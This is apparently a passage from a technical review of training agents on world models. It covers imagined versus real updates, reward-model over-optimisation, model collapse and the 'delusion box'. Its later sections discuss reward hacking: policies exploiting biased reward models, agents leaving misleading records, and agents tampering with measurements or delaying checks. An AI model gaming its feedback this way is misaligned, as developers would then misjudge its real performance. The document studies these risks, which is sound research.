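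In sleep-time compute and Anthropic's dreaming, sleep mostly means doing work when no user is waiting. Neither changes the model's weights. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* reports that animals replay memories while awake as well as asleep, and that the joint reactivation linking separate memories happened mostly while they were awake. An agent's idle period depends on its user's schedule and the price of computation, not on any known biological need to stop working.

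### A night of updates without a real outcome

In the model by Spens and colleagues, a real result arrives after every three offline actions. But overnight training can update an agent hundreds of times before anyone uses it again. In Kieto's battle-arena game, the policy's sudden collapse showed up only in the real games played alongside the training. A personal assistant that trains overnight may have no comparable check during training, so its first real test would be the user's work the next day.

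Even then, the evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose the assistant handles 20 tasks a day and one night's training lowers its success rate from 60% to 50%. Detecting a drop of that size at two standard errors would require results from about 200 tasks before the change and 200 after it, or ten days of use on each side. If training continues every night, the weights will have changed nine more times by then, and it will be hard to tell which night's training caused the drop. Meanwhile, the records used for each night's practice will include the worse policy's behaviour.

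*Sleep-Time Training* starts each day with the final weights from the previous night and does not select among saved versions. This keeps a four-day benchmark simple, but in everyday use, if one night's training made the agent worse, the next night's would start from those worse weights. A developer could keep the old weights and compare both versions on saved tasks before morning, at least for tasks that can safely be run twice. However, saved tasks cover only what the user has already asked for, so the new weights may still fail on new requests.

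## How imagined rewards can displace real feedback

An agent can keep receiving real feedback and still end up pursuing what its world model rewards. This could happen in four ways. Imagined updates may outnumber real ones and crowd them out, or a biased reward model may favour the wrong behaviour and ruin the policy. Experiments show that both can happen. Models may also train on their own output until they lose the original data, though researchers have documented this mainly in text and image generators, not in world models. Finally, an agent that can influence its own feedback may come to prefer the simulated kind, but this is so far a theoretical argument.

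### When imagined updates outnumber real ones

Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the force of a robot's grip, on a scale where 0 is best for real cups and 1 is best for the cups in the world model. Both returns fall off equally steeply around their best points:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\theta) = -\tfrac12\theta^2, \qquad J_{\text{imagined}}(\theta) = -\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 .$$

A small real update pulls $\theta$ towards 0 with a strength of $\theta$, and a small imagined one pulls it towards 1 with a strength of $1-\theta$. With $n$ imagined updates per real one, the pulls balance when $n(1-\theta) = \theta$, so the policy settles at

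$$\theta = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For $n = 20$, the policy settles 20/21 of the way to the model's optimum, or about 95%. It loses 91% as much real return as it would if trained in imagination alone, so the real updates help very little. With equal numbers of real and imagined updates, it would settle halfway and lose 25% as much as with imagination alone.

The error arises because the imagined and real returns peak at different grip forces. If they peaked at the same force, 20 imagined updates per real one would just get the policy there sooner. The ratio of imagined to real updates also matters less if the real return falls off more steeply. If it falls off 20 times as steeply as the imagined return, the policy settles halfway between the two peaks even at a ratio of 20 to 1.

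MBPO's usual settings come close to this example. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the published algorithm updates the policy only on imagined steps, but the standard configuration fills 5% of each training batch with real ones. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared this configuration with plain SAC, which uses only real data, and kept rollouts to one step so that errors could not compound. MBPO did better on six tasks from Gym, the collection that had established its reputation. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar tasks and the same physics engine, but on six of the 15 tasks tested there, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned all six.

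On two of those tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the share of imagined data in each training batch. Returns fell as the share rose, and when a simulated humanoid was learning to stand, even a small share reduced them severely. They also replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every imagined step was correct. MBPO could then learn tasks it had completely failed before, but it still did not beat SAC in four of six tasks. Wrong predictions therefore explain only part of the problem. MBPO also makes 20 updates per real step, and that many updates can leave the policy and value networks less able to learn.

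A year later, the same researchers reported in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) that the humanoid's world model predicted rewards near zero for steps whose real rewards were much higher. One network was learning to predict both the robot's motion and its reward, and the motion targets were on such a different scale that the network failed to learn to predict the reward accurately. Because 95% of each batch was imagined, these near-zero rewards far outnumbered the correct ones.

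The fix was to scale the two kinds of target separately and to predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. MBPO then beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed, even though its training batches were still 95% imagined. This is good evidence that the large share of imagined data hurt performance mainly by amplifying a fixable error. Two variants of MBPO that filter out or penalise uncertain predictions, including the one from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, also failed on the humanoid task until they used the same fix.

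### Where more imagination stops helping

Imagined data have errors, but a small amount of real data can mislead an agent too. Suppose an agent estimates the best grip force from a few real attempts, and the estimate is right on average but has a variance of $v$. The world model's answer is always off by $b$. If the agent takes a weighted average of the two, the weight on the model that gives the smallest expected squared error is

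$$w = \frac{v}{v + b^2}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $v = 4$, the model should get a weight of 0.8. The expected squared error is then 0.8, compared with 4 for the real attempts alone and 1 for the model alone. With 16 times as many real attempts, $v$ falls to 0.25 and the model's weight should fall to 0.2.

Lai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a bound on how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. One term in the bound shrinks as the agent gets more data, real or imagined, while another grows with the share of data that is imagined. They also trained a controller to adjust MBPO's settings during training. In all six simulated tasks, it gradually raised the share of real data, and in almost all of them, adjusting this setting alone kept much of the benefit of adjusting them all. The controller had learned from many earlier MBPO runs, so the experiment shows which schedule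 works but does not offer a way to save real data.

*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) suggests a different schedule, in which imagined data can slow learning early on, while the model is still inaccurate, and helps most later. Both findings can be right, because $v$ and $b$ are both large at the start and shrink with experience. Which one shrinks faster probably depends on the task.

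In other experiments, too, adding more generated data eventually stopped helping. In *BiTrajDiff* (2025), which adds generated trajectories to a fixed set of recordings, an augmentation ratio of 30% to 50% worked best. Ratios up to 20% helped little, and performance declined at 100%. In *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), the gains on two robot tasks with a drawer levelled off at about 150 generated trajectories. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the quality of imagined rollouts matters more than their number. The best ratio depends on how wrong the model is, so there is no reason to expect the same one to work best for all systems.

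Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal-VLA*, therefore measure the error and set the ratio accordingly. Their program trains a robot policy with GRPO on both real and imagined attempts. At intervals it replays the actions of recorded real attempts in the video model and compares each attempt's advantage in the model, $a$, with its real advantage, $b$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sum ab}{\sum b^2}.$$

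If the model predicts differences between attempts that all failed in reality, $\lambda$ falls, and the program gives imagined attempts less weight. If the model fails to predict real differences, $\kappa$ falls, and the program collects more real attempts.

On LIBERO's Spatial suite, $\lambda$ stayed below 0.5. At that level, using unweighted imagined advantages to estimate the real ones gives a larger squared error than using zero for every attempt. A policy trained only on imagined attempts still improved there, from 63.6% to 75.2%. As long as $\lambda$ is positive, imagined advantages tend to be higher for attempts with higher real advantages, so even very inaccurate updates can be useful.

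Chang and colleagues also trained a two-armed robot to fold a T-shirt, and tested each policy 50 times.

| Training | Real attempts used | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 58 |
| Then imagined attempts only | 0 | 68 |
| Then real attempts only | 160 | 86 |
| Then half real, half imagined | 80 | 84 |
| Then a mixture set by $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ | 44 | 84 |

The last three results are practically the same, since two percentage points correspond to one T-shirt. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact saving in robot time is uncertain.

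The saving looks less impressive on LIBERO. The calibrated mixture averaged 68.8% with about 21,800 simulator attempts per suite, and training without a world model gave 67.7% with 38,400 attempts. But WoVR, which never mixes real attempts into its policy updates, reported 69.5% from the same starting policy with only 2,500 per suite. If that figure holds up, a better world model refreshed once can replace a lot of real feedback.

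### Real feedback can be scarce and narrow

In the T-shirt experiment, a small amount of real feedback alone worked no better than training purely in imagination. With a robot budget similar to the calibrated mixture's, training only on real attempts reached 66%.

One reason is that real attempts often produce no update in GRPO. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so GRPO can't learn from them. Chang and colleagues use more of their real attempts on tasks with mixed results, which raised success on the Spatial suite from 81.4% to 85.0% without increasing the total number of real attempts.

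An agent can also overfit when it trains too many times on too little real data. When Lai and colleagues gave SAC 20 updates per real step instead of one, it did worse on some complex tasks, such as the four-legged Ant, because it overfitted to the few real steps available. MBPO had much less of this problem because its model kept generating new simulated steps.

Imagined data can add variety with little effort. *From Word to World* found that, in a text world of science experiments, an agent learned as much from imitating 1,000 simulated successes as from 1,000 real ones, and more from both sets together. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a robot policy trained in a video model beat one trained directly on about 2,500 real attempts, by 66.0% to 58.8%, even though the video model had learned from only 500. These results support letting imagined rewards influence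 a policy, but errors that push it in a consistent direction remain a concern.

### Noise averages out, but bias doesn't

Timor and colleagues, whose error bound separates wrong rewards from wrong dynamics, also examine what wrong rewards do to policy updates. They study REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that estimates the gradient of the return from $K$ rollouts. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\tilde g$ the estimate, the expected squared error is

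$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde g - g\rVert^2 = \frac{V}{K} + \lVert \nabla B\rVert^2 ,$$

where $V$ is the variance of an estimate from one rollout and $B$ is the total reward bias that the policy collects. Random errors with a mean of zero only increase $V$, so more rollouts remove their effect. They do nothing to $\nabla B$.

For example, let $V = 4$ and $\lVert\nabla B\rVert^2 = 0.25$. With 16 rollouts the error is 0.5, half of it from bias. With 1,600 rollouts it is 0.2525, nearly all from bias. The extra rollouts make the agent's estimates cluster more tightly around a wrong direction, without correcting it.

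When imagined rollouts take little compute, it is better to spend a budget for human judges on many rough verdicts than on a few careful ones, provided that the rough ones aren't biased. Suppose the average of three independent verdicts on one rollout costs three times as much as a single verdict and has a third of the variance. Spending the same money on one verdict for each of three rollouts reduces noise in the judging just as much, and it also averages out ordinary differences between rollouts.

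Some reward biases are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. GRPO also cancels any error that a whole group shares. But if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, an extra 0.01 at every step lets it earn more by stalling.

The reassuring result about noise assumes that each error is independent of what the agent did. Errors by tired human judges may come fairly close to that. But when a frozen reward model scores certain images wrongly, it gives them the same wrong score every time. Even if its errors average zero over all situations, they can still act as a bias, because a policy can learn to reach the situations that the model scores too high.

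In *GroundedDream*, one such model, a success classifier, judged 500 simulator videos and got 468 right. It mistook 24 of the 224 failures for successes and 8 of the 276 successes for failures, so it estimated a success rate of 58.4% when the true rate was 55.2%. Even this small bias could be harmful if the 24 false successes have something in common, such as a cup held just in front of the shelf, because training would then make that behaviour more frequent.

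### Over-optimised reward models

The classic measurements of this danger come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), one large reward model stood in for human judgment. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those. The learned score kept rising, while the "true" score from the large model rose at first, then peaked and fell. When a program simply picks the best of $n$ answers, the gain in true score follows

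$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimised one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance.

In their reinforcement learning runs, a penalty for moving away from the original policy did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from that policy. But in Kieto's battle-arena game, only a similar constraint stopped the policy from collapsing. These results are compatible if such a constraint mainly keeps the policy from going past the point where the true score peaks.

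Updating the reward model helps more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained it over several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared. The most robust choice was to restart the policy from its original version each round, as World-VLA-Loop does with robots.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested how much real feedback is enough. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs, and computed the real reward by running tests on them. A deliberately simple reward model predicted that reward from surface features of the code. In one run, the reward model stayed frozen. In two others, they retrained it every 25 steps on 10% of the latest attempts, with labels from either the tests or a language-model judge. The table shows average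 rewards over the last 25 of 400 steps, and the highest 25-step average of the real reward during each run.

| Source of reward | Final reward used in training | Final real reward | Best real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Updated with a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests on every attempt | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

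The run with the highest training reward wrote by far the worst programs. Testing one attempt in ten achieved 86% of the final real reward from full testing, and test results were clearly more useful than a judge's opinions. But even the policy trained on real test results ended well below its best, so wrong rewards can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. The table also covers only one random seed.

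Reddy and Karmakar had hoped that the reward model's error on the checked attempts would warn them of trouble, but its rank correlation with the gap between predicted and real reward was only 0.06. The overall success rate can be a poor warning too. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies, trained on visual rewards, that succeeded more often overall even as one specific kind of failure became more common. For instance, successes can rise from 50 to 70 in 100 attempts while attempts with the wrong object rise from 5 to 20, as long as other failures become rarer.

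In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation of an imperfect objective will become harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The failed warning sign supports the first claim. The second doesn't follow so easily for a robot or a coding agent, because its developers can measure real outcomes during training and go back to an earlier version, provided that the damage shows up in their measurements and is reversible.

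### Models that learn from their own output

Generative models can also drift from reality by training on what earlier versions generated, which researchers call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and so on. Later models lost rare content first and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. When a random 10% of the original text stayed in the training data, the decline was minor.

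Chance alone can remove rare events from the data used to train successive models. Suppose one in 100 recordings of a walking robot shows a fall, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it generates 100 new recordings, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows a fall. If none does, the next model, trained only on those recordings, would never generate a fall, and neither would any later model. After five rounds, the chance that falls have disappeared is about 73%.

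If the original recordings stay in the training set, the fall cannot disappear from the data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) made this argument precise for linear regression. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the previous data, but if the data accumulate, it never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times its first value. In round $n$ the new data make up only one $n$th of the total, so they add an error proportional to $1/n^2$, and $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ sums to $\pi^2/6$. Experiments with text, image and molecule generators showed the same contrast. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates collapse mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and says that mixing in real data largely avoids it.

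Most world models aren't at risk of this form of collapse. In Dyna, MBPO and Dreamer, the world model learns only from real experience. ReCal-VLA also updates its video model on old and new real attempts.

A weaker version of the problem remains, because the policy determines what the agent records. A robot that stops picking up cups by the handle collects no new data about handles, and if its old recordings are deleted, its world model will gradually forget them. Full collapse could occur if a simulator trained on its own rollouts, or if one language model acted as both agent and simulator and was trained on the transcripts. Keeping the real data would help in all these cases, but it would not add anything the data never contained.

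### The delusion box

In all the cases so far, a training program decides what the agent learns from. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that can decide this itself. Between the agent and its environment is a device they call the delusion box. When the environment produces an observation $o^e$, the agent receives

$$o = d(o^e),$$

and its own actions determine the function $d$. It can leave its observations unchanged, or it can program the box to show the highest possible reward at every step, whatever is really happening.

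Ring and Orseau analyse idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They argue that an agent designed to maximise reward would use the box to make up its own observations. So would an agent designed to observe a particular goal, and one designed to predict correctly, because the box can show the goal or make everything predictable. An agent designed to seek knowledge would leave the box alone, since it would learn nothing about the environment from observations it had made up.

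Ordinary model exploitation does not require an agent to choose a simulation over the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, which made fireballs vanish in the learned game, had no action that would have let it choose that game over the actual one. Exploitation also does not require an intention to deceive. When Reddy and Karmakar instructed a language model to write subtly wrong code that would fool a judge, it mostly wrote correct code. But among 32 honest attempts at a problem, the most overrated one scored on average 0.53 higher with the judge than in the tests.

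Exploitation could turn into a preference for simulated reward only if the agent had actions that affect its own feedback, such as editing its records or deciding when to return to the real environment. Training would also have to credit those actions with the simulated reward that follows, and the agent would have to look far enough ahead for the change to increase its expected reward.

Suppose real work earns an agent a reward of 0.6 per step. Switching to simulated feedback takes 10 steps without reward, after which the agent earns 1 per step. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, working is worth 6 and switching is worth 3.5. With a horizon of 100 steps, working is worth 60 and switching is worth 90. If only real outcomes counted towards the return, switching would never be worthwhile.

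Some current designs partly meet these conditions. In Sleep-Time Evolving, the agent's behaviour during the day shapes the records from which a program builds the night's practice world. An agent could in principle make its practice easier by leaving misleading records. But ordinary training does not credit daytime actions with rewards from night-time practice, so it does not reinforce such behaviour. That would change if a developer trained the agent on its total reward over many days and nights.

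*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) discusses agents that decide whether to rely on a world model's feedback or return to the real environment, a choice the Doom agent did not have. It notes that today's agents rarely judge this well. Reddy and Karmakar list related risks for systems whose reward depends on checks against reality, including agents that tamper with the measurements, delay the checks or make only claims that are easy to confirm. In their experiments, no program attacked the testing software.

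Letting an agent choose its own training data is not dangerous in itself. RECON's explorer seeks out real situations that the model may have wrong, much like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. An agent that chose its data by how much reward the model predicted would have the opposite incentive. It would stay where the model's largest overestimates of reward were never tested against reality.
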